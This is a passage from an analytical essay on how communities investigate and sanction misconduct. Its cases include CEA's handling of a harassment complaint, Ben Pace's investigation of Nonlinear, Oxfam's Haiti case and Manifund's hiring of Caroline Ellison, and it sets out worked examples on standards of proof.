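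Lorenz didn't believe this. Riley had sent the document to five people at the start, so she thought it absurd to call it a confidential complaint. She agreed that CEA still owed his complaint some confidentiality, but said his conduct in writing the document was a separate matter. Human resources could have locked the document away, told him to stop sharing it, asked him to resubmit his complaint without other people's private details, and opened a second case about what he had written.

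Her solution removes most of the conflict that Robinson described. CEA could have kept Riley's complaint confidential from the colleague it concerned while investigating Riley for the passages about Lorenz. The conflict arose because staff treated the whole document as a single case, as Ruth's director would if he handled her whole letter as a personnel matter.

One commenter, who later deleted the posts, defended CEA more fully, arguing that an employer shouldn't alert the subject of a complaint or punish the person who made it, and that nobody in the discussion had read the document. Others pointed out that Robinson had never said the complaint was about Lorenz. Lorenz and her partner said that nobody had raised a problem with her behaviour at work. Robinson accepted that a workplace complaint doesn't require anyone to disclose a colleague's assault.

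The defender was right that readers had to rely on Lorenz for the document's wording. But two outside reviews went against Riley, and Robinson did not dispute Lorenz's description when he had the chance. The defender also won a smaller argument, against a commenter who had suggested that human resources should have torn up the document. An employer that destroys a written complaint destroys evidence. It should keep the original where few people can open it and circulate only what each reader needs.

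The commenters couldn't settle why CEA's response changed so much between the first finding and the end of the appeal. Lorenz had told a board member she would write publicly, and she knew that a senior man in the community had contacted Robinson about the case, but she said she couldn't tell whether these had made the difference. The second finding was also more serious than the first and criticised CEA itself, which could explain the change even if CEA didn't fear publicity. Robinson cited legal limits on what he could share.

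Lorenz also objected that CEA's lawyers kept returning to what Riley had intended, and seemed to take his word for it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose own conduct Effective Ventures had investigated earlier, agreed with her on this point. He wrote that a focus on intent moves attention from what happened to whether someone is a bad person, which prompts others to defend them. This is an example of the moral naivety that researchers have described in charities. An organisation that assumes its staff mean well, and then decides complaints by intent, will seldom find misconduct.

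### Where the process broke down

CEA's errors fall at almost every step, but the evidence for them varies.

| Step | What went wrong | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | For nine months nobody treated the passages about Lorenz as a case of their own | Robinson accepts it |
| Scope, after she complained | The lawyers tested for harassment but not sexual harassment, and left out the managers who had read the document | Lorenz, reporting what CEA said in the appeal |
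| Choice of investigator | In-house lawyers, whose team already had the document, did the interviews | Lorenz |
| Interim protection | Separate rooms were the only protection during the nine months | Lorenz and her partner |
| Access to evidence | Lorenz could not read the document before the decision | Lorenz; the second investigator criticised it |
| Finding | She heard the result from CEA's lawyers and not from the outside counsel | Lorenz |
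| Remedy | Riley could still attend the events she organised | Lorenz; Robinson did not dispute it |
| Appeal | It produced a fuller finding, but only after she had resigned | Lorenz |

The failure in the first row did the most damage, because none of the later steps could begin until someone opened a case. Robinson acknowledged that CEA should have investigated without waiting for Lorenz. Lorenz pointed out that she was able to complain only because one recipient told her, against management's wishes. If everyone had followed CEA's process, she would never have learned there was anything to complain about.

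By Lorenz's account, CEA's policy already required managers who observed suspected harassment to act or risk discipline. When she asked why CEA hadn't investigated the managers, its lawyers said they had wanted to finish quickly for her sake and that CEA investigating itself would have caused delay. They had not asked her whether she wanted a faster investigation that left out the managers.

A new policy would do little about that, because the people responsible for enforcing the old one had all received the document. A better rule would send any complaint involving the chief executive, human resources or the legal team straight to the board, which would appoint the investigator and receive the report. The board did this at the appeal, nearly a year after Riley wrote the document, and its investigator reached a clearer conclusion than the first review. But a board can also be too close to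 managers. During the appeal, one board member described the document to Lorenz as "an overshared HR document", although the first review had already called it harassment.

Sarah Gokhale, who now works with Lorenz to collect incident reports, says in the Lorenz announcement that she left CEA because of how it handled the case. She gave a critical exit interview, but nobody passed it on to the leadership. Boards could ask to read such interviews, at least when a departing employee mentions harassment.

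Anyone going through an internal process should also keep track of legal deadlines, because a slow investigation can outlast the employee's right to sue even if the employer runs it in good faith. Commenters warned that American workers often have only 180 days to file a discrimination claim, and that British deadlines are strict as well. Lorenz got help from a women's legal advice line and from friends who knew the law, and she advised others to look for support outside the organisation from the beginning.

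### How sure an investigator should be

Nobody at CEA had to work out whether the document existed or who had written it. Ruth's director has a harder case because there may be no witness to the conversation about the log. He has to decide how sure he must be before finding against the team leader, and any standard he sets will lead to some wrong decisions.

This example uses invented numbers to show the mistakes an investigation can make. Suppose investigators receive 100 reports, of which 90 are true. Their ordinary process upholds 70 per cent of true reports and clears the accused in 90 per cent of false ones. It therefore upholds 63 true reports (0.7 × 90), misses the other 27, and finds against one innocent person (0.1 × 10).

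A stricter process, which requires more proof, upholds only 40 per cent of true reports but clears the accused in 98 per cent of false ones. If 90 of every 100 reports are true, it upholds 36 of them and misses 54. It wrongly finds against one person in every 500 reports.

The balance looks different if only half the reports are true:

| Process | True reports out of 100 | Guilty people found guilty | Guilty people missed | Innocent people found guilty |
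|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90 | 63 | 27 | 1 |
| Strict | 90 | 36 | 54 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary | 50 | 35 | 15 | 5 |
| Strict | 50 | 20 | 30 | 1 |

With 90 true reports, the strict process spares 0.8 innocent people and misses 27 more guilty ones, or about 34 extra misses for each innocent person spared. With 50 true reports, it spares four innocent people and misses 15 more guilty ones, or fewer than four extra misses for each innocent person spared. The processes are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the number of true reports.

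The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. An organisation could take his ratio literally and count each wrongful finding as ten missed cases. If 90 of 100 reports are true, the ordinary process then does less harm, equivalent to 37 missed cases compared with 56 for the strict process. The strict process does less harm when only 50 are true, with a total of 40 compared with 65. The two do equal harm when about 73 are true.

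People who argue about the right standard of proof are often disagreeing, without saying so, about how many reports are false. Neither side can look up the figure, because an organisation knows which reports it upheld but not which were true. The share of false reports probably also varies with the kind of report, since first-hand accounts should be more reliable than third-hand rumours.

An investigator can't safely decide a single case from the overall share of reports that are true. If 90 per cent are true, then any report is more likely than not to be true before anybody opens the file. An investigator who reasoned this way would uphold every report, including the ten in 100 that are false, and the accused would have no way to defend themselves. The preponderance standard makes sense only if the investigator applies it to the evidence in the case.

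The calculation also affects what an organisation should say about people it has cleared. With 90 true reports, the ordinary process clears 36 people, 27 of whom did what the report said. With 50 true reports, it clears 60 people, 45 of whom are innocent. "We could not establish this" is accurate in both cases, but "the complaint was false" would be wrong about most of the people cleared in the first. If the organisation disciplines people whose complaints fail, most of those it punishes in the first case will have told the truth.

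Better evidence can reduce both kinds of mistake at once. If a more careful process upheld 80 per cent of true reports and cleared the accused in 95 per cent of false ones, it would make fewer mistakes of both kinds than the ordinary process, whatever share of reports was true. It would cost more, and some conversations leave no record. But the team leader's alleged order concerned a computer file, and most systems record who deleted what and when. If the director secures a copy of those records on the day Ruth writes to him, he may have much less need to decide which of the two men to believe.

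## Investigating accusations in public

Ruth's director can question both men and impose an outcome because he runs the organisation. In other cases, the accused people run the organisation, or the accusation arises somewhere that no employer controls. A colleague or a reporter may then investigate, but nobody has to answer their questions, and publishing is the only sanction they can impose.

The residents of the San Francisco house tried to judge a case among themselves in a document that TIME obtained. One asked how to live with someone who had an X per cent chance of having done something horrible. Another replied that 1 to 10 per cent of people have committed sexual assault, so each resident already had a 27 to 96 per cent chance of living with such a person. That range is correct for about 31 housemates picked at random, but two women had accused this particular man, who denied it.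 The women came away believing that the mediator did not want them to go to the police. The mediator told TIME that people had misrepresented her words, that involving the police can traumatise someone again, and that she believed the women.

### How Ben Pace came to investigate Nonlinear

In March 2023 Kat Woods, a co-founder of Nonlinear, applied to spend a week at a shared office that Ben Pace managed for Lightcone, the nonprofit behind LessWrong. Nonlinear is a small charity that helps launch projects to reduce catastrophic risks, including those from AI. The references Woods gave were positive, but someone else told Pace that former employees felt taken advantage of over pay and were afraid to say so. He let her come anyway because, as he explained in *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (Pace, 2023), people could easily abuse a system that barred visitors on vague anonymous reports.

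Another person in the office raised the same concern on the first day of the visit. Pace drafted a short warning for the office chat, saying he couldn't vouch for the reports but took them seriously. The person asked him not to post it, fearing that Nonlinear would retaliate against the former employees. Pace came to think that a warning would only expose them unless readers found it convincing, so he set out to check the accusations himself.

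The work took seven months part-time, about 320 hours by his count, and he later said he probably wouldn't have started if he had known how long it would take. He spent more than 30 hours on calls with 10 to 15 people who had dealt with the founders. The two former workers, whom he called Alice and Chloe, spent dozens of hours explaining what had happened. Four interviewees talked only after he agreed not to share what they said with CEA's Community Health team, and some thought that talking could cost them funding. A manager on the team replied that the team did not see pursuing justice as its mission and often had information it could not make public.

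Pace has acknowledged that his plan to build a case strong enough to protect his sources tilted the inquiry against Nonlinear. He thought a credible threat of retaliation justified this, but wrote that if the threat turned out to be groundless, he had made a fairly serious mistake.

### What he published

Pace published his post on 7 September 2023. At the top, he told readers that he had searched for negative information and that they should allow for this. He described two women who had travelled the world living with their bosses, with little money of their own and few other people to talk to, and who were afraid to speak about it afterwards. He was 90 per cent confident that both had taken physical and legal risks they regretted, had ended up worse off, and had needed months to recover, and 85 per cent confident that they had good reason to fear retaliation. He recommended that professional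 communities exclude Nonlinear. He also paid each woman $5,000 of his own money.

Nonlinear had learned of the planned post less than a week earlier. About 60 hours before publication, the founders spoke with Pace on a call for three hours, and he summarised their answers in the post. They told him that Alice was lying and asked for a week to gather documents. Pace and Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, refused. The founders saw a full draft only in the last day or so and threatened to sue for libel if Lightcone did not wait.

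An outside reader who saw the draft at about the same time found a mistake. Pace had quoted bad reviews of a company that Emerson Spartz, another Nonlinear co-founder, used to run, but the reviews were written after Spartz's time as chief executive. Pace said in *All of Ben Pace's Comments + Replies* that he was glad of the correction. Two hours before publication, the same reader sent messages that contradicted another claim, but Lightcone decided it was too late to change the post.

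Many readers took Pace's summary of the call to be Nonlinear's whole answer. Spartz asked him to put a notice at the top saying that Nonlinear disputed at least 85 claims, and Pace added one on 11 September.

### What the documents settled

Nonlinear replied that December with a long post and an appendix of about 200 pages, including contracts, messages and payment records.

| What Pace reported | What Nonlinear answered | What stayed unresolved |
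|---|---|---|
| Chloe's pay was verbally agreed at about $75,000 a year, but she got $1,000 a month and living costs | A written contract set out the $1,000 stipend and paid expenses, together worth about $70,000 | Whether travel and lodging chosen by an employer should count as pay |
| Nobody would fetch vegan food for Alice when she had Covid, so she barely ate for two days | The house had vegan food, and the founders offered to cook it and bought more while ill or injured themselves | How much help reached her, and when |
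| The women could not live apart from the founders, who discouraged contact with family and partners | Alice lived apart for two of her four months, and Chloe's boyfriend stayed for two of her five | What the founders said in private |
| Woods asked Alice to carry illegal drugs across a border | Woods asked for legal medicine from a pharmacy | Whether the request included recreational drugs |
| Chloe felt pressed to drive abroad without a licence | She wanted to drive, and Nonlinear would have paid for taxis | How free she felt to refuse |
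| Woods threatened Alice's career to keep her quiet | Woods warned Alice that she would answer publicly if Alice kept spreading falsehoods | Whether what Alice had said was false |

The records most weakened the claims about contracts, payments and purchases. One of Pace's colleagues conceded that someone seemed to have given Lightcone a substantially misleading account of the food episode, but still thought Alice was more reliable overall than Woods and Spartz. Pace's summary of the founders' position had mentioned recreational drugs, and Spartz had called it a good summary. Nonlinear objected that Pace left out the rest of the message, in which Spartz wrote that some points still needed clarification.

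Chloe argued in a comment that the contract and the salary were not the main problem. She described constant bargaining over ordinary needs, such as a lift to a medical appointment 30 minutes away. The contract can't confirm or refute that account. The founders remember the atmosphere as warm and generous.

The alleged threat mattered most to Pace, who said he would not work with anyone who silenced former staff. Both sides agree that Woods mentioned possible damage to Alice's career. Nonlinear argues that someone facing false rumours may defend herself, and that it is fairer to warn the other person first. That is reasonable if the rumours were false, and at least some of what people believed about Alice's pay was false. But Woods could have corrected the figures by showing the payment records, without mentioning Alice's career.

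Nonlinear also argued that any organisation should expect about two unhappy employees out of 21, since half of all workers feel undervalued. By Pace's count, however, only Alice and Chloe had worked in person with the founders. If that is right, the good reviews from remote staff are weak evidence about what living with the founders was like.

Nonlinear explained the accusations by saying that both women had long-standing mental health problems and that Alice had accused many earlier employers and acquaintances of abuse. It withheld the details of those cases, so readers could not check them. Pace had already reported that several people doubted Alice's honesty. He trusted her because she readily produced messages and bank records, and because people who doubted her generally trusted Chloe.

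The reply also included several paragraphs of anonymous accusations against Pace. Nonlinear then told readers not to think much worse of him, because it had deliberately made the passage one-sided and had not heard his side. The parody made a fair point about method, but readers may remember the accusations anyway.

### The argument over the investigation

Most forum readers had sided with Lightcone in September, partly because they disliked the threat to sue. Opinion was more divided after the reply. A law student with no ties to either side published a long critique that month. The student argued that Lightcone had spent hundreds of hours collecting accusations while avoiding three of the five people present for most of the events, and had then refused to wait a week for their evidence. The student thought Nonlinear had probably made mistakes too, but wanted Lightcone to retract the post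 and apologise.

The critic and Habryka agreed on a neutral description of the case, and the critic put it to three journalists without naming anyone. One would have delayed publication. Another said it depended on the evidence, which the accused should be able to produce quickly, and warned against letting them stall. The third was wary of promising sources a publication date, since an investigation isn't finished until the facts are established. Two of the three were the critic's bosses, so they were not a representative sample of journalists.

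Pace responded that he would recheck the two or three claims that Nonlinear's reply most contradicted. His colleague now leaned slightly towards thinking Lightcone should have waited, but still saw strong reasons against waiting.

### TIME and Bloomberg

TIME had reported on the same communities in February 2023, after interviewing more than 30 people. Seven women described experiences ranging from harassment to sexual assault. The reporters checked these accounts with others involved and with people the women had told soon afterwards, and against documents from the time. TIME also printed replies, including one from Julia Wise, who doubted that the movement itself was responsible.

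An article that names nobody can still have consequences if someone with authority already knows part of the story, as Owen Cotton-Barratt's resignation from Effective Ventures' British board showed. But other readers could not tell whom to avoid.

A few weeks later, Bloomberg published interviews with eight women, five of whom said that men in the community had committed sexual assault or misconduct against them. One source said that a prominent AI researcher had sexually abused her, and that she lost job offers, speaking engagements and invitations to AI events after she confronted him. She said people told her that accusations like hers held back AI safety, and that one suggested she kill herself. Because Bloomberg named neither her nor the researcher, outsiders could not ask him for his account or the event organisers for their reasons.

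On LessWrong, some readers treated the Bloomberg article as old news about men whom community groups had already excluded. Commenters guessed at the identity of one unnamed man and complained that the article had not mentioned his exclusion. Another commenter pointed out that an online meetup had hosted the man they had in mind as a speaker in 2020. One woman who works in AI research wrote that minimising responses like these drive women out of the field. Another woman said she had never experienced anything close to misconduct there.

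Several commenters asked whether abuse was any more common than elsewhere. One gave an example in which 1 per cent of men harass women. A group of 1,000 people that is 10 per cent female would have 100 women and nine harassers, while an evenly split group would have 500 women and five harassers. If each harasser targets one woman, 9 per cent of the women in the first group are harassed, compared with 1 per cent in the second. Women in a mostly male movement could therefore be much less safe even if its men behaved no differently from men elsewhere.

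### How long to wait for a reply

Newspapers normally ask the accused to respond to each serious accusation before printing it, and allow anywhere from hours to weeks for a reply. A court gives the defendant the evidence and months to prepare. Pace gave Nonlinear about three days to answer an account of events that were more than a year old.

A week would probably have been enough to produce the contract, the payment records and the messages about food, which account for the clearest errors, but it would not have settled what people said in private. This suggests that delaying publication by a week or two is very useful, while waiting much longer mostly helps an accused party who wants to stall.

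Pace's sources feared what Nonlinear might do before publication. That is a serious reason to keep an investigation quiet, but Nonlinear already knew about the post when it asked for the week's delay. An investigator can tell the accused that any attempt to punish a source before publication will be included in the article. Sources can also agree from the start to a range of publication dates, so that the investigator can delay for new evidence without breaking a promise.

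Pace also argued for speed more generally, saying he wanted to catch bad actors before they became powerful. He pointed out that people had known of serious accusations against Sam Bankman-Fried when Bankman-Fried was still a minor figure. Pace has said he would rather share a terrible accusation when he is 25 per cent confident in it than wait until he is 90 per cent confident. If his estimates are accurate, three out of four accusations he shares at the lower level will be false, and readers who repeat them are likely to leave out the percentage.

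### Names, sources and money

Pace named the founders, gave the women pseudonyms and asked readers to respect their privacy. A commenter thought this unfair, but job seekers need to know which employer is accused and don't need to know which former assistant made the accusation. The pseudonyms hid the women's identities from strangers and future employers, but not from Nonlinear.

Accusing an organisation's founders as a group can also spread blame too widely. Becker, one of Pace's interviewees, asked him to remove the third co-founder's name because, as he understood it, both women wanted to shield that man. Pace acknowledged that he had no reports of the man intimidating anyone and removed him from the sentence accusing the founders of intimidation, but left his name elsewhere. An investigator could avoid this by checking before publication which claims apply to each named person.

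Careful newspapers know who their anonymous sources are and look for independent support for what they say. TIME and Pace both spoke to people the women had confided in at the time. Such witnesses make it unlikely that a woman invented her story later, but they can't show that she understood the original events correctly. Courts are stricter. They usually let the accused know who the witnesses are and question them, and few of TIME's sources would have talked on those terms.

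Most large American newspapers refuse to pay sources, because payment gives people a reason to exaggerate and makes readers doubt them. Courts generally allow witnesses to be compensated for expenses and lost time, but not paid for their testimony. Pace disclosed his payments and described them as compensation for the women's courage, time and permission to publish. One of them wrote that the idea of an article had frightened her, so money was probably not why she talked. But Pace had committed to paying before he saw Nonlinear's evidence, and linking the money to publication gave Nonlinear an easy objection. It would be better to pay sources an hourly rate for help with documents, whether or not anything is published.

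### Corrections and lawsuits

Pace kept a list of his edits at the end of the post and linked to Nonlinear's reply at the top. One edit corrected the post to say that the payments came from his own funds, not Lightcone's. These are good practices, but someone who read the post in September, avoided Nonlinear from then on and never returned to the post would not have seen the changes. An investigator who has recommended that others exclude someone should send corrections to the people known to have acted on the recommendation.

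A newspaper has lawyers and usually insurance, and witnesses in court can't normally be sued for defamation over their testimony. Pace had neither protection and wrote that his savings would not come close to covering a libel suit. He argued that if people could expect such suits, only the very few teams willing to pay for a defence would make accusations public. Nonlinear decided not to sue, saying that a lawsuit would make an AI catastrophe more likely.

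Attributing an accusation to a source does not usually protect the person who repeats it. In 1989 the US Supreme Court upheld a libel verdict against an Ohio newspaper that had printed a witness's claims about a candidate for judge. The paper had not listened to a tape the candidate supplied or interviewed a key witness, and the justices concluded that it had deliberately avoided the truth. Declining to wait a week for documents is different, and no court has ruled on Pace's post, but the case is still a good reason to look at whatever the accused offers. A threat to sue should make an investigator check more carefully, even if it is meant to frighten.

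### Publishing or keeping it private

The best argument for publishing is that newcomers can miss private warnings and the accused cannot answer them. Nonlinear complained that Alice and Chloe had been telling people about it for a year and a half, and that event organisers had withdrawn invitations. Alice had moved in with the founders after one long conversation at a conference and a video call. Publication gave future recruits a warning and gave Nonlinear specific claims to refute.

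The argument against investigating accusations in public is that a public accusation can't be taken back. Woods wrote that she couldn't eat or sleep after the post, and Nonlinear took three months to finish its reply. Alice and Chloe were harmed too, because Nonlinear described their mental health to thousands of strangers in that reply. A private inquiry could have corrected the errors about food and pay without anyone else hearing them, but it would have needed Nonlinear's consent or someone with power over Nonlinear.

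Consent to an investigation is sometimes possible. In 2022 a rationalist meetup organiser objected after Habryka and his wife, who oversaw such meetups, barred him from an event over accusations of misconduct. She agreed to be bound by a community panel's decision. The panel's rules entitled the accused to hear the allegations promptly and to propose witnesses. Its public report gave the findings it could support and, at his request, omitted the allegations it could not. Nonlinear's founders might have refused such a panel unless a funder had insisted, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had given Nonlinear $599,000 in the first half of 2022.

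## Sanctions, exclusion and return

After a panel, an employer or a journalist concludes that an accusation is true, someone still has to decide what happens to the accused. The cases described so far cover most of the sanctions a mission-driven community can use.

| Sanction | Case | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Private warning | Julia Wise spoke to Owen Cotton-Barratt about his behaviour in 2021 | When the behaviour stops, or someone complains again |
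| Conditions on taking part | CEA ordered Riley and Frances Lorenz to have no contact | When the employer lifts the order |
| Event ban | Effective Ventures barred Cotton-Barratt from its activities | After two years |
| Loss of a job | Riley resigned after CEA began a process | When another employer hires the person |
| Refused funding | The Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommendation over a researcher's public statements | When a funder changes its mind |
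| Public disavowal | Ben Pace recommended that professional communities exclude Nonlinear | No fixed point |

Forum moderators can also ban a user. No one decides how severe the total penalty will be, however. An event ban is mild for someone with a secure job elsewhere but severe for a student who hoped to find a first job at the event. A funder or a shared house that hears about the ban may then add its own penalty.

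### Small penalties first

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared lasting arrangements for managing a shared fishery, forest or irrigation canal, some of them centuries old, with others that had failed. She listed eight features that the lasting ones tended to share, including graduated sanctions. Users who broke a rule faced a penalty that depended on the seriousness and context of the offence, imposed by other users or by officials answerable to the users.

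In some Japanese villages that shared mountain land, a guard who caught someone gathering plants out of season could demand cash and sake on the spot. For worse offences, the village could take a villager's tools, bar him from the land, or eventually banish him. Ostrom thought the small first penalty worked because most offenders were ordinary members who had given in to temptation or had a bad year. A light fine reminded them of the rule and showed everyone else that it was being enforced, while a heavy one might have turned a member against the system over a single mistake.

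Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found that the evidence mostly supported her principles.

Part of this also applies to mission-driven communities. A first warning can stop behavior such as clumsy advances, shouting and late payment of contractors, provided a second step exists and somebody remembers the warning. The Cotton-Barratt case lacked the second step, because Wise had no policy on when to take a concern to the board.

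Other parts of Ostrom's work apply poorly to research communities. A farmer who takes too much water harms his neighbours a little and can pay them back, whereas a sexual assault harms one person a great deal. Ostrom's principle ties the penalty to the seriousness of the offence, so it does not support letting a rapist off with a warning. Her villagers also lived beside their land and could not easily go elsewhere, which made even a small fine effective. Someone warned by one AI safety nonprofit can take a job at another where nobody knows about the warning. Ostrom also measured whether institutions lasted, but a village can keep its forest for 300 years while treating some of its poorer members unjustly.

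### The quiet departure

An employer with strong evidence of misconduct by a senior person can often avoid a hearing and a possible lawsuit by letting him resign. Colleagues hear that he has left to pursue other things, and the next employer hires him without knowing about the evidence.

Oxfam, the British aid charity, did something close to this after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti. In 2011 it investigated reports that staff there had paid women for sex, among other misconduct. It dismissed four men and let three resign, including the country director, who was offered a "phased and dignified exit". According to Oxfam's internal report, he had admitted using prostitutes at his residence. In 2018, after *The Times* revealed the case, he denied this and said he had had a relationship with one Haitian woman and had not paid her.

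He had taken a job in 2012 with another charity, Action Against Hunger, in Bangladesh. That charity said it had checked with Oxfam before hiring him and had heard nothing about the investigation or why he had left. Former Oxfam colleagues had given him good references in a personal capacity. Within months of dismissing one of the men, Oxfam itself took him back as a consultant in Ethiopia, which it later called a serious error.

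The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, published its inquiry in June 2019 and gave Oxfam an official warning. It found that Oxfam had tolerated poor behaviour, had dealt more leniently with the country director than with junior staff, and should have told the Commission more in 2011. As a result of the secrecy, Oxfam stopped bidding for British government money for about a year, and thousands of regular donors cancelled their gifts within days of the first article. Its managers did have reason to avoid a contested dismissal in 2011, which could have dragged on in a disaster zone and forced frightened women to give evidence. The country director's resignation got him out of Haiti quickly, but the managers could have accepted it and still told his next employer why he had left.

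### Asking the last employer

Aid organisations created the Misconduct Disclosure Scheme so that they could routinely tell each other about sexual misconduct by former staff. The Steering Committee for Humanitarian Response, an alliance of large aid networks, launched it in January 2019. Before hiring someone, a member organisation uses a standard question to ask the person's employers from the previous five years whether they found that the person had committed sexual exploitation, abuse or harassment, or were investigating such a claim when the person left. Members agree to answer other members' questions in the same form.

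The second half of the question covers people who resign during an inquiry, so resigning no longer leaves them with a clean record. Because each employer keeps its own files and answers on request, the scheme also avoids the risks of a central file.

The organisers report that members have made tens of thousands of checks since 2019 and rejected hundreds of applicants, so well under one check in a hundred has stopped a hire. The checks are still worthwhile because they take almost no effort, though nobody knows how many of those applicants would have offended again. The totals also leave out anyone who expected a check and did not apply.

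The scheme can identify only people who have been investigated. Suppose 100 people have each harassed one colleague and are now changing jobs. If a fifth of the victims reported it, employers investigated half of those reports, and investigators upheld 70 per cent of these, the scheme would identify seven of the 100. If only half of all employers took part, it would identify three or four. Better reporting would raise the figure more than any improvement to the form.

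### Could AI safety do the same?

A version for AI safety would be simple to write. Frances Lorenz and her colleagues plan to ask funders for minimum standards, which could include a duty to ask and answer this question. The duty would need to cover more than employment, because many people in the field are grantees, fellows or volunteers, and those who run fellowships may not think of themselves as former employers. Riley's case would fit the aid sector's form exactly, because two outside reviews found harassment and he resigned afterwards. At present, a future employer would learn of those findings only if it asked CEA and CEA chose to answer.

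Many employers confirm only dates of employment because they fear defamation suits, but the law gives them more protection than that caution suggests. In England, an employer who answers a prospective employer's question has qualified privilege, which protects an honest statement even if it turns out to be wrong, but not a malicious one. Since a House of Lords decision in 1994, the employer also owes the former employee reasonable care. Five years later, the Court of Appeal held that a council had given a fair reference by telling a new employer that a man left under a settlement while suspended over alleged gross misconduct. Since 2019, California, where much of the AI safety field works, has expressly protected an employer who says, without malice, that it would not rehire someone because it determined that he had committed sexual harassment.

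Both protections cover a reply to someone with a reason to ask, but they give much less cover to a message in a group chat of 80 people or a document that anyone with the link can read. An employer that has promised silence in a settlement may also have given up its freedom to answer, so it is better to think about the next employer before anyone signs.

British and European privacy law requires that personal data be shared only for a lawful reason, be accurate, and include no more detail than the purpose needs. The rules are stricter for information about crimes and people's sex lives. These conditions would be hard for a shared list to meet. In 2009 the British data regulator raided the Consulting Association, a firm that kept secret files on more than 3,200 building workers for about 40 construction companies. Some workers were in the files because they had raised safety concerns or joined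 union campaigns. A mission-driven community's list could also come to include dissenters, with "hard to work with" entered beside "harassed a colleague". Limiting what is shared to findings of defined misconduct, made after the accused had a chance to reply, would keep dissenters out.

The information organisations pass on also matters. Suppose five event hosts each hear the same accusation and judge it separately, using the ordinary process from the earlier example, which upholds 70 per cent of true reports and 10 per cent of false ones.

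| | All five exclude him if each decides alone | All five exclude him if each copies the first to find against him |
|---|---|---|
| The accusation is true | 17% | Over 99% |
| The accusation is false | 0.001% | 41% |

Copying shuts out nearly every guilty person, and also four in ten innocent people. In practice the five hosts would look at much the same evidence, so their separate judgements would agree more often than the table suggests. But the table still shows why a host should pass on its findings and reasons along with its decision, and why the accused needs a way to correct a mistake in one place and have the correction reach the other hosts.

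In a discussion under *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?* (Young, 2026), Austin Chen, who runs a small grant platform, called for an "AI safety court" that would hear accusations and publish its verdicts and reasons for event hosts and admissions staff to use. He thought mediation or arbitration might also work. Nathan Young, who had started the discussion, wanted some kind of reporting service for AI safety, perhaps several, but could not see how to prevent a chilling effect. A court like Chen's could not summon anyone, and its verdicts would matter only if funders and hosts agreed beforehand to respect them. It would also need insurance against libel suits.

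### Caroline Ellison at Manifund

By then, Chen had become the subject of the community's sharpest recent argument about return. His platform, Manifund, matches donors with charitable projects, many of them in AI safety. On 11 September 2026, *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) announced that he had hired Ellison, the former chief executive of Alameda Research, the trading firm that spent customers' money from Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX. Ellison had pleaded guilty to fraud, testified against Bankman-Fried and received a two-year sentence. She was free by January 2026.

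Ellison had already been at Manifund for two months. She began a work trial on 13 July and a full-time job on 10 August, and throughout she published research and helped users under the name "Carol". She explained that she had not wanted the job announced publicly in case she lost it a month later. Chen apologised for what he called a "minor deception", but defended it by saying that people often work with someone famous who is using a pseudonym.

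His reasons for hiring her were partly personal. He liked her blog and had invited her to Manifest, a festival connected with the prediction market he co-founded, where she asked him about a job. He also felt indebted to the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's charitable arm, which had given his company early funding and paid for the conference where he met his wife. He believed in redemption and thought she had earned a chance by admitting her faults, working to repay creditors and serving her time. He also needed capable staff, and she had built a tool that found several wrongly recorded transactions, worth five or six figures, in Manifund's database.

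A commenter pointed out that most of this explained why Chen wanted to hire Ellison in particular, and asked whether he had advertised the job or considered anyone else. Another, Cate Hall, said it showed "truly terrible judgment" and would hurt other EA organisations too.

The most consequential objection came from Zachary Robinson, the chief executive of CEA, who had earlier led Effective Ventures' American charity through the FTX collapse. He said he believed in second chances and had once briefly managed a funder's criminal justice programme. But he thought a community should wait for someone who has harmed it to earn its trust, and that going from prison for financial crime to influence over charitable money within months was too fast. A recent conviction for financial fraud would rule a person out of a finance job at CEA, regardless of publicity. Robinson also blamed both of them for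 unilaterally making a decision that affected so many others, and took Ellison's acceptance of the job as a sign that she was not on her way to regaining trust. CEA would not give Manifund a platform in its programmes, including recruiting booths at its events, "for the foreseeable future".

Toon (2026), in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*, reported this under a heading that said CEA had banned Manifund. Robinson's wording was narrower. He did not say Manifund's staff were barred from events, and he wrote that Manifund was free to make its own hiring decisions. Chen publicly called CEA's response "entirely reasonable", though on 12 September he had written that the affair "might be lights out for Manifund".

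### What would earn trust back

Chen and Ellison asked people to judge Ellison by her present work. Chen pointed donors to Manifund's public code, accounts and data, and to the record of every change she had made to the software. Robinson wanted her to show that she had changed before she took a role with influence over money, so good work in such a role did not count for him. He doubted that finance or philanthropy was the right place to show this change, and he did not say how long she should wait or what evidence would satisfy him.

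The two men could agree on everything Ellison has done since 2022 and still disagree about the job. She agreed in 2024 to give FTX's creditors "substantially all of her assets", according to a report carried by Binance, and Protos, a cryptocurrency news site, reported a five-year trading ban in August 2026. Those penalties address what she deserves, but donors also need to know who would notice if something went wrong. Chen wrote that before Ellison arrived the people behind Manifund were "just me", so she had one colleague to check her work. Hiring an outside accountant, or giving her a job with no access to payments, would have addressed much of Robinson's concern without anyone having to decide whether she had reformed.

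Ellison's use of a pseudonym weakens Chen's case more than he allowed. Two months of careful work is some evidence of competence. But users who dealt with "Carol" had no chance to decide whether they trusted Ellison, and the people whose trust she most needed learned that Manifund had kept something from them. Telling the larger donors privately before the trial would have had little downside for her.

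Some critics cared more about the money Manifund had received from FTX. Piancey (2026) reported in *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* that FTX's bankruptcy estate had sued Chen's company for $508,000 in 2024, then added Manifund in July 2025 and raised the claim to at least $1,508,000. The dispute began with a $500,000 Future Fund grant. In replies on the EA Forum, Chen explained that the grant had let successful traders on his market choose which charities received donations, that Manifund had already given most of it away, and that it had offered to return the rest.

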